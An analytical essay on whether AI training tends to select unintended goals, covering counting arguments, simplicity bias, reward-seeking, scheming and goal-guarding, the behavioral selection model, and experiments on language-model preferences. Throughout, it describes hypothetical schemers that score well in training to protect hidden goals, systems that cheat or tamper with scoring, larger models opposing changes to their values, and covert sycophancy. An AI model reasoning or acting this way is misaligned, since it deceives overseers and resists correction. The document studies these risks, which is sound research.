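A count may be the best guide you have when you know almost nothing about the process and there is one obvious way to list the possibilities, as with the gas leak. If an unknown machine picks goals by an unknown method, the rarity of friendly goals is a good reason not to assume that it will pick one. But there is no single obvious way to list goals, so even then the count supports caution rather than any particular number. AI training is also not an unknown process, because developers choose the data and the rewards and can test what comes out. Each thing they learn about how training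 selects goals lowers q, so their estimate depends more on t.

Learning more about training may not be reassuring, because t could turn out to be high. In the EA Forum discussion, Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict counting argument is very weak and thought the hazy one weak too, though he wouldn't call it "no evidence". He found it more plausible that developers' training methods, including their data, could reward systems that scheme over honest ones. Nora Belrose replied that "no evidence" fairly describes a negligible amount of evidence, and that she saw no need to address Barnett's scenario without a concrete proposal of how it would happen.

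Rejecting the count doesn't show that t is low, either. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", but Barnett thought it was too early to be so confident about future systems. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes a reason to think schemers are likely, but it doesn't justify an estimate that low. Such an estimate needs evidence that training works against schemers, which Belrose and Pope only briefly sketch in the essay.

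## What training selects for

Developers don't draw a goal from a list. They take a network that has learned to predict human writing, reward some of the things it does, and keep the result. Which goal the finished system has, if any, depends on what the network was like before the rewards began, which behaviour the developers rewarded, and how inductive bias settles the choice between solutions that earn the same reward. A rough way to put these together is

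$$P(g\mid\text{training})\;\propto\;P_0(g)\times F(g)$$

P₀(g) is the weight that the starting point and the inductive bias give to goal g. F(g) is the probability that a system with that goal would behave throughout training in the way the developers reward. The symbol ∝ means that you work out the product for every goal and then divide each product by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The draw is even if every goal has the same P₀ and the same F.

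### Starting from human text

Developers call the text-prediction stage pretraining, and reinforcement learning starts from the parameters it produces. By then the network has concepts of honesty, revenge, customer service and killer robots, because people write about all of them.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner, who also led the work on the power-seeking theorem, suggests that later training changes an agent more easily in ways that use concepts it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and then gets a fright from a bear can learn to run from large furry animals. If that's right, goals that people often write about have a large advantage over goals such as putting each atom in some arbitrary place, which make up most of goal space on some ways of counting.

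*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a stronger theory, in which pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training makes one of them permanent, so that the model's goals would be that character's. The possible characters include kind doctors and patient teachers, but also science fiction machines that turn on their makers, so starting from human text makes human-like goals more likely without making them good. Kokotajlo considers it an open question whether long reinforcement learning would remove this effect.

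### Simplicity bias

Since many parameter settings can produce the same function, some functions could be much more common than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked how often each function comes up when the parameters are random. They used a general result about procedures that turn an input into an output. If you pick the input at random, the probability of getting a particular output x satisfies

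$$P(x)\le 2^{-aK(x)+b}$$

Here the input is a setting of the parameters and x is the function it produces. K(x), the complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates x. Nobody can calculate this exactly in general, so researchers estimate it, for example from how far a compression program can shrink x. The numbers a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function's probability is at most about one in a million if it takes 20 bits to describe, and at most about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if it takes 100 bits.

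The bound applies only if the procedure is much simpler than its outputs and many inputs lead to the same output. It also sets only an upper limit on how common each function can be, so it doesn't prove that some functions are far more common than others. But it implies that if some are, they must be simple.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, you could try ten billion random settings of the network and almost certainly never see the same function twice. But some functions came up repeatedly. Their frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function turns up about 1% of the time. All the common functions were simple.

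Those parameters were random, but developers use trained ones. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) checked whether training keeps the bias. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary version that works through the data in batches.) They trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even numbers from odd ones, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They did this a million times from different random starting points. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as even or odd, and the network could have learned any of them while still getting all the training images right. Yet a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs.

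They then estimated how often each labelling would come up if you picked parameters at random and kept only the settings that got every training image right. For the common labellings, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Training therefore behaved roughly like the formula at the start of this section, with F equal to 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. Any tendency gradient descent might have to favour settings that are easy to reach made little difference in this experiment. The results were similar for pictures of clothing and for film reviews. Developers can also change the bias. When Mingard and colleagues added a component designed for images, one labelling with a single mistake became noticeably more likely.

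These are the best measurements of inductive bias available here, and they are strong evidence against the idea that training is equally likely to pick any function. But the networks were small, had only two possible outputs, and had nothing one would call a goal. They were also tested on new images of the same kind as the training images, whereas the worry about goals is about what a system does when its situation changes.

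### Which goals are simple

We can use a bias towards simple functions to predict a network's goals only if we know which goals are simple for that network. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity and found that they broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they could detect. The researchers left open which measure best fits the real world.

Pretraining also changes which goals are simple to specify. Suppose it would take 10,000 bits to define helpfulness from scratch and 500 bits to define paperclips. With a = 1 and b = 0, the bound's ceiling for helpfulness is lower than its ceiling for paperclips by a factor of 2⁹⁵⁰⁰. If a pretrained network already has both concepts, specifying either goal only requires pointing to the right one, which takes perhaps 15 bits. The two ceilings are then equal. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure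 the real ones in a large model.

Ngo and colleagues point out that a bias towards simple goals doesn't necessarily favour desirable ones. They also expect it to favour goals with few restrictions, because "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a certain time". This could make good behaviour spread to situations training never covered, but it could equally turn a goal about the current task into one about the distant future. Steven Byrnes remarks that the simplest possible goal might be something like blackness, and a powerful system that pursued blackness would be a disaster.

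### Reward as a target and as a shaping force

Developers control reward more directly than any other part of the process. Ngo and colleagues expect that, other things equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. The intended goal usually does, but so do other goals. One is convincing human raters, who have some false beliefs and so may score a convincing answer above a true one. Another is getting a high recorded score, which correlates with reward by definition, whatever the task. Many tasks also require resources, so training might reinforce gathering them until the system pursues them for their own sake.

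Turner thinks reward strengthens whatever led a system to the rewarded action, so a system trained on reward need not end up wanting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the button strengthens whatever led it to spot the rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. A robot that wants tidy floors even has a reason not to press it, since doing so would gradually turn the robot into one that wants button presses and doesn't tidy.

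Turner grants that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. But if an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but very few people make that their main aim.

This shows that selecting for reward doesn't guarantee a reward-seeker, but people still disagree about whether it makes one likely. The essayist Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, as *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records. Turner later limited his essay's claim to one family of algorithms, though that family includes PPO, which developers have often used on language models. His essay also left out pretraining. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022,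 partly because a pretrained model has the concept of reward from the start. If the model reasons about how to score well, training can strengthen that reasoning. He still doesn't expect a system to become a reward-seeker spontaneously.

Varied training may push in the same direction. If there are 100 equally common kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind is strengthened in about 1% of attempts, while a habit of working out how the task will be scored could be strengthened in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this effect, in which a motive can also become dominant because it lets the system improve faster. But doing what the user wants also applies to every task, so the argument favours general motives over narrow ones without deciding between reward and helpfulness.

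### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to organise these possibilities in December 2025. Their behavioral selection model treats a system's motives as things that training can keep or discard, and asks which ones cause themselves to be kept. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's follow-up, develops it. In simplified form, the causal graph is a chain:

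$$\text{motive}\to\text{actions}\to\text{task results}\to\text{reward}\to\text{influence after release}\to\text{long-term power}$$

A motive is fit if the actions it leads to during training cause it to keep influencing the system's behaviour once people are using the system. Motives aimed at quite different points in this causal chain can all be as fit as possible.

| Kind of motive | What it aims at | Why it does well in training | What it might do after release |
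|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence after release, or something just before it, such as reward | It aims at what training selects for | Go on trying to score well, perhaps by tampering with the scoring |
| Schemer | Something that influence makes possible | Doing well keeps it in place | Turn against its developers when that pays |
| Kludge (a mixture of drives) | Many things earlier in the chain, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Training has tuned the mixture | Carry on with old habits, which may suit new situations badly |

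All of these would behave alike in training. They would all cheat on a test, for example, if cheating scored higher and nobody noticed, so we can learn little about a system's motive from seeing it cheat. The motive matters a great deal, though, because a strong reward-seeker that became more capable would look for new ways to control its score, while a kludge that had only picked up some cheating habits probably couldn't carry out an elaborate and unfamiliar plan.

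Since behaviour can't distinguish them, the outcome depends on what Redwood calls implicit priors, which correspond to P₀ in the formula. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have a single goal that applies everywhere, which may make them simpler than a kludge. But a schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its real goal. The part of that reasoning about when to stop is never used during training, so it might gradually disappear, leaving a plain fitness-seeker. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer schemers than their number in goal space suggests, but nobody has shown that unused reasoning of this kind disappears in a large model.

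Trying to train away the motives that developers can detect may make things worse. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a system control of its own training inside a sealed environment. If a system cares only about its current reward and believes the offer, it should set the reward to the maximum, revealing its motive. A system that wants to stay in use would decline. If developers keep training until no system fails the test, they may have selected for systems that want to stay in use, or for reward-seekers that no longer believe honest offers.

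Training doesn't automatically favor a system that sincerely wants to help, because that system is at a disadvantage whenever undetected cheating scores higher. Inoculation prompting, where developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the scoring, may reduce this disadvantage. An obedient model can then exploit the scoring without violating its instructions, and so score nearly as well as a dishonest one.

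Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out many of the specific ways motives could arise. It also leaves out reflection, which Mallen says might turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems want, since a system that thinks about what it wants may change its mind. Much of what people care about comes from culture rather than from what helped their distant ancestors reproduce. AI systems currently tend to lose track of what they are doing in very long tasks, but with better memory and more communication among copies, their motives could keep changing long after training. The model is therefore better at listing possible motives than at predicting which will last.

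### Six hypotheses from AI 2027

Kokotajlo's forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and concerns a fictional system called Agent-3. Agent-3 does the work of a research engineer and was trained mostly on tasks that software scores automatically. A small part of the training rewards it for following a specification, or spec, a document that describes how it should behave. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour.

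| What Agent-3 might pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals written in the spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the spec differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, including resources and knowledge | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as goals from fiction or from moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |
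| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against one another | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The first six rows are the hypotheses, and the last two are ways of combining them. The columns add up to far more than 100% because several rows can be true together. All three people say they are extremely uncertain, so the figures are most useful for showing where informed people disagree.

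The case for reward as the system's goal has one of the widest gaps. The main argument is that a system with any other goal will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will correct it each time until it pursues only reward. But training is finite, so if following the spec and pursuing reward require different actions in only one attempt in a million, a run of ten million attempts gives training about ten chances to correct the system. Another goal might also match reward perfectly throughout training and be easier to learn. In an experiment that Kokotajlo mentions, a network learned to head for the corner where the cheese had always been rather than for the cheese.

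"A distorted version" covers cases where the AI internalizes the spec, but not in the way its writers meant. For example, if the spec tells Agent-3 to serve humanity, it might consider whether its employer should slow down. That would take time away from its tasks, so training would favour the conclusion that its present work already serves humanity.

All three forecasters think it at least 80% likely that Agent-3 would have different goals in different circumstances, and they agree more closely on this than on anything else in the table. It might obey the spec where the spec plainly forbids something and pursue reward the rest of the time, like a company that maximises profit but would put profit aside to help if its town flooded. If trained systems are like that, it is wrong to picture training as drawing a single goal for each system, whether or not every goal is equally likely to be drawn.

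Kokotajlo does consider the size of goal space. The forecast lists the fact that the vast majority of possible goals fall under "something else" as a point in favour of that category. The point listed against it is that, for most of those goals, it is hard to think of any plausible reason why an AI would develop them.

### Why reward might leave the goal free

*Superintelligence’s goals are likely to be random* accepts that training selects, and argues that with a capable enough system it can't select for goals. Take a system that wants something in the long run, understands that it is in training, and realises that training will change it if it scores badly. If it wants paperclips, it will expect fewer of them after such a change. So for now it tries to get the highest reward it can, as it would with almost any other long-term goal. Let c be the parameters that make the system capable and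 g the parameters that hold its goal. Once it is capable enough, its reward R no longer depends on g:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial g}=0$$

Here, small changes to the system's goal would not affect its reward, so gradient descent has no reason to favor one goal over another. More training makes the system better at getting reward but does not change its goal.

This reply doesn't rely on the principle of indifference, so the objections to counting don't apply to it. Most of the obvious remedies also wouldn't fix the problem it describes. Better raters wouldn't help, because the system would give even a perfect rater what the rater wanted. A wider range of training tasks wouldn't help either, because the system would try to do well on all of them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* makes the related, more general point that training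 on outward behaviour leaves much about a system's goals undetermined.

In one respect, selection could be worse than neutral, because training could remove short-sighted bad goals and leave far-sighted ones. Ngo and colleagues describe a system with a bad goal. If the system looks only a short way ahead, it acts on the goal during training, earns a low reward, and gradient descent corrects it. If it looks further ahead, it behaves well until training is over, and the goal survives.

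But a goal isn't random just because reward doesn't affect it. With no slope, gradient descent doesn't push the goal in any direction, so you'd expect the system to keep whatever goal it had when it became this capable. The essay's answer to this objection is that the system's whole design may still be changing. It compares this to networks that first memorise the answers to arithmetic problems and later, quite suddenly, apply a general rule that had been forming in the same parameters from the start. A more capable agent might form inside a less capable one in the same way, and when it took over, it would have its own goal, which reward had never shaped. The essay acknowledges that it isn't clear how general the arithmetic result is. That result also concerns a change of method rather than goal, and a new agent that reused the old one's concepts might reuse its aims too.

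"Random" also means something weaker here than an even draw. According to a footnote, short goals may be more likely than long ones, and the claim is that developers can't deliberately control the result. A roulette wheel heavily biased towards red would be random in this sense. Under the reply, F in the formula is the same for every goal, so P₀ determines the outcome.

This works only if F is almost exactly the same. If the detour through long-term planning makes a system fail one extra task in a thousand, it fails 1,000 extra tasks in a million, and gradient descent can favour a system that simply wants to do the task. A highly capable system might make the detour with almost no extra failures. The argument also assumes that a system's goal can vary while its abilities stay fixed. Belrose and Pope reject this picture of a goal slot. In a kludge, the same parameters could produce both the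 drives and the skills, so changing the drives would change the reward.

### When goals form

According to Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a schemer must understand its own situation, have a goal that extends beyond the task that training scores, and conclude that getting reward now will serve that goal. Training directly pressures a system to care only about what happens within the scored task. Concern for anything later has to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining or a preference for goals with no time limit.

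A model might first learn to care about its users and only later become able to reason about its own training. It would then have the same reason to protect its goal as a model that wanted to make paperclips. It would try to score well so that training wouldn't change it, and if it succeeded, it would keep the goal its developers wanted. If the model instead understood its training while its goals were still unsettled, it could protect whichever long-term goal began to guide its plans from correction, and early accidents might determine which goal that was.

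Language models don't fit neatly into either story. Their pretraining includes text about AI training, so in one sense they understand it very early, before any reinforcement learning. But a model can know facts about training without using them to protect a goal, and a model with no lasting goal has nothing to protect. Reinforcement learning on easy tasks may then instill simple habits of helpfulness well before the model can plan over months. The essay's argument would still give reason to worry about what follows, because developers keep training and each new round could replace the agent that had the good habits.

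Doing well in training might not protect a system's goal. Gradient descent changes parameters to raise reward even when the system is already trying hard, and its goal could drift as a side effect. A schemer that does well in training to protect its goal would therefore give up what it wants now and might lose the goal anyway. Drift is also a problem for developers if the system's goal is a good one.

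The researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for training than natural selection, because developers choose what to select for. If people bred humans to be friendly, and the cleverest of the friendly ones ran the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly work until their abilities were far beyond those of humans today. Like AI developers, breeders judge by behaviour, and a clever enough animal could in principle fool them. Breeding works because animals usually become friendly long before they are clever enough to pretend. Whether the same holds for AI depends on how quickly systems become capable and how closely developers monitor them along the way.

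### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Some invented numbers show how much depends on each part of the dispute. Let I mean that the system has an intended goal, U that it has an unintended one, and T that it behaved throughout training in the way developers rewarded. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid T)}{P(U\mid T)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(T\mid I)}{P(T\mid U)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which come from the starting point and the inductive bias. The second compares how well the two kinds of goal fit training.

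| Prior odds, intended to unintended | Intended goals fit training with probability | Unintended goals fit with probability | Odds after training | Chance of an intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:999 | 1 | 0.001 | about 1:1 | 50% |
| 1:999 | 1 | 1 | 1:999 | 0.1% |
| 9:1 | 1 | 1 | 9:1 | 90% |
| 9:1 | 1 | 0.001 | 9,000:1 | 99.99% |
| 9:1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9:1 | 47% |

Someone who counts goals starts with odds of about 1:999 that a system has an intended goal. If training removes 99.9% of the unintended goals, the chance of an intended one rises to a half. The free-goal reply implies that training removes none of them, so the chance stays at one in a thousand. That reply matters much less if pretraining and inductive bias already favour intended goals by nine to one, because training that doesn't favour any goal over another then leaves a 90% chance of an intended one. The last row is for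 people who worry mainly about bad scoring. If raters often reward cheating, a system with the intended goal may fail to behave as training rewards, and favourable starting odds then do little to make an intended goal likely.

Both sides could therefore accept the formula and still reach opposite conclusions. Experiments can help estimate how often various goals fit training. The prior odds are harder to estimate, since they depend on what is simple for a large pretrained network. An unintended goal also needn't be deadly, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction.

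The 0.001 in the first row is an average over all the unintended goals, so it also doesn't show how the chance of fitting varies among them. Each of 999 equally likely goals might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting, or one might always fit while the other 998 never do. The odds are about even in both cases, but in the second the only unintended goal left is one that passes every test the developers used in training, as a schemer's would.

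## What experiments show about the goals trained systems acquire

Experiments can test two parts of the argument from goal space: whether trained systems acquire goals, and whether those goals look as if they were picked at random, with every possible goal equally likely. Most recent work uses language models, and the easiest goals to study are those a user gives a model in a prompt.

### Goals that a user sets

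A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To tell these apart, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build towers from simulated blocks 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%, so it needed several to be confident. In the simplest task, it had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them.

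The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job. From this they calculated how well its towers should turn out if it used the skill fully. With R for average performance, the score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full ability}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Towers built from two of four blocks average 15 cm when the blocks are picked at random and 17 cm when they are the two tallest. A model that can measure well enough to find the two tallest every time, but whose towers average only 16 cm, scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

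Most of the models didn't use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. When prompted to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers, but they still fell short of what it could do.

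The models came out in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model as well as the task. But the study covers only toy blocks and models from early 2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following year pursued their goal with great effort. The study also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score for the user's goal could therefore be a sign that the model has another goal.

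Arghal and colleagues tested more directly for competing attractions. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to walk through a grid with walls to reach a goal square. They rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and the agent did about equally well each time, as you would expect if it was heading for the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and got through in every run.

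The next grids had a key but no door. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Other grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was distracted by something that mattered in its training data rather than by an arbitrary feature of the grid. They would need to test other useless objects to rule out the possibility that anything unusual would have the same effect.

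The researchers also used the rough maps they had decoded from the model's internal activity to examine its mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from the model representing the grid poorly rather than pursuing the goal weakly. But altering the model's activity at a single layer didn't reliably change its behaviour, so the decoded map may not be what determines its moves.

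### Preferences about the world

To look for values that no user had supplied, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would predict its answers:

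$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an event's average utility, σ² is the variance of its utility from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models' preferences formed fewer cycles. If a model chose between every pair at random, a quarter of all groups of three events would form a cycle. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

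Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers fitted a curve to how much each model valued different numbers of lives, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The exact ratio is less reliable than the preference behind it, because the ratio is sensitive to errors in the fitted curves. If the utility of N lives is a ln N + b, with a = 0.5 for both countries, an error of 0.5 in one country's b changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

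Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to having their values changed. When choosing between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, GPT-4o gave distant rewards more weight than a constant monthly discount rate would give them. People discount money in much the same way, so the model could have learned this pattern from human writing without having any long-term plans.

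Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from much of the same text. If each model drew its values separately and at random from a huge space, we wouldn't expect larger models to agree more than smaller ones. The shared values could still be bad.

A common criticism is that forced choices show only how a model answers forced choices. A model with no preference still has to pick a letter, and the same model might answer differently in the middle of a long conversation or while playing another character. The researchers partly addressed this by asking each question with the options in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. But even perfectly consistent answers don't show that a model would act to bring about the events it prefers.

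### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and found consistent rankings, which predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes near the top and others near the bottom. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes.

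| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A prompt urging the model to do well, against one that didn't | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is close to chance, with a margin of error of about two and a half points either way. The models could have written better, because they usually did when urged to try harder. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore it, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. A consequence could therefore affect a model's work if training had taught the model how to respond to it, but the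 model's own ranking of outcomes made no clear difference.

This is a serious problem for treating the fitted utilities as goals. A goal, as defined here, organises behaviour, and these preferences apparently didn't. Training may still produce harmful goals, but a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to identify one. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier evidence that some kinds of training make models behave in misaligned ways.

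Preferences about a model's own work may be different. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and then had them start on the one they picked. In one experiment, a model could do a certain number of items or twice as many. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models.

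In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions rated 310 points lower on Elo, the scale used to rate chess players, which means the models would choose one only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the unwelcome truth without having to lie.

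The models mostly agreed about which kinds of question they preferred. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement and unrelated rankings would score about 0. For tasks from different industries, the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models didn't agree at all.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain some of these preferences. Developers often reward models for tedious work, for instance, and there is no obvious reason for a model to dislike tasks from the property business. But the preferences aren't random, because 20 separate random draws wouldn't agree so well. The researchers made the models' favourite questions by letting models write anything, then working backwards from the text to a question that would prompt it. Models may choose these questions because the answers are the kind of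 text they were most likely to write anyway.

### One set of preferences or several

A model that chooses inconsistently may have a single ranking and depart from it at random, or it may switch between several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested these explanations on seven models with freely available parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. For each kind of judgment, the models compared every pair from a list of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings.

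If all the inconsistency comes from equal amounts of random noise around one ranking, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for that kind of noise to explain. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

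The researchers predicted models' choices better by assuming that a model first picks one of several rankings at random and then chooses by that one. Such a mixture can form cycles even if each ranking is consistent, as a committee's votes can. Predicting some models' choices on a task took only one ranking, while for others it took between four and five. For Gemma 4 31B, it took one for the runaway car and about three for jokes.

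This partly conflicts with *Utility Engineering*, where one set of utilities describes a large model's preferences well. Breaking the rule about percentages doesn't by itself refute that description, because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, and unequal noise can break the rule even when there is a single ranking. But independent noise around one ranking, however large, can't make a model usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the largest models in the earlier one may have been more consistent.

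The rankings shouldn't be treated as separate personalities, because several models also needed more than one ranking for half-lives, where there is a right answer and values shouldn't matter. Patchy knowledge could produce that result, and Chawla and colleagues say they describe behaviour, not a mechanism. Still, their findings make it harder to believe that training gives every model one goal. A model that draws on several rankings might act on different ones in different conversations.

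### Coherent and incoherent mistakes

The argument from goal space is about a system that consistently pursues the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often models' mistakes look like that. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One system always answers 4, while another answers 4 half the time and −4 the other half. Their answers are equally far from the truth, but the first is consistently wrong and the second is erratic. Statisticians separate the two with the formula

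$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

where bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers are spread around their average. The first system has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 16. Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first system scores 0 and the second scores 1.

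One study tested several models on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less coherent it was, meaning that variance between attempts made up a larger share of its error. Among repeated attempts at the same question, those with unusually long reasoning were also less coherent, though about as accurate. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent than the smaller ones, and sometimes less.

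Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

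This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because incoherence here means the share of a system's error that comes from variance. If a system's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 while its variance stays at 1, its incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, even though it makes far fewer mistakes and is no more erratic. Erratic answers can also come from someone with a steady goal. A student who only wants to leave an exam early may guess at random, and the guesses will look incoherent to anyone who scores them as attempts to pass.

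The study also used tasks with clear right answers, where its authors think developers were unlikely to reward the wrong thing. They worry that if the training objective itself is wrong, consistent errors will come to dominate as systems improve. Averaging many answers reduces variance, but it would not correct a goal that is wrong every time.

One of their reasons for expecting incoherence is a kind of counting argument. Systems that optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems that change over time, so they conclude that we shouldn't expect AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort. But developers do put in considerable effort, and we can't tell from the rarity of optimisers how much is enough.

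These results are compatible with the finding that preferences become more consistent as models get larger. A model can answer a forced choice with one letter, while a programming task may take hundreds of steps. A model could have stable preferences and still lose track of what it is doing during a long task.

### Choosing goals freely

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose what to aim for in a game where the player is an apprentice alchemist. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks one of six potions to make and then guesses its recipe, which is two or four ingredients in a particular order. Some recipes contain clues to others. The game ends with a surprise test on every potion. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times.

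People tended to explore, learning one recipe after another and then practising them in turn. In 40% of rounds they made the potion they had chosen, and they scored 64% on the final test for these potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they kept making potions they had already worked out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, though it improved when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like a person and did very well on the test.

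The researchers measured variety with entropy. A player who chooses all six potions equally often has an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79, and one who always chooses the same potion has an entropy of 0. People averaged 1.67 and most of the models scored lower, so people's choices were closer to an even draw than those of most models.

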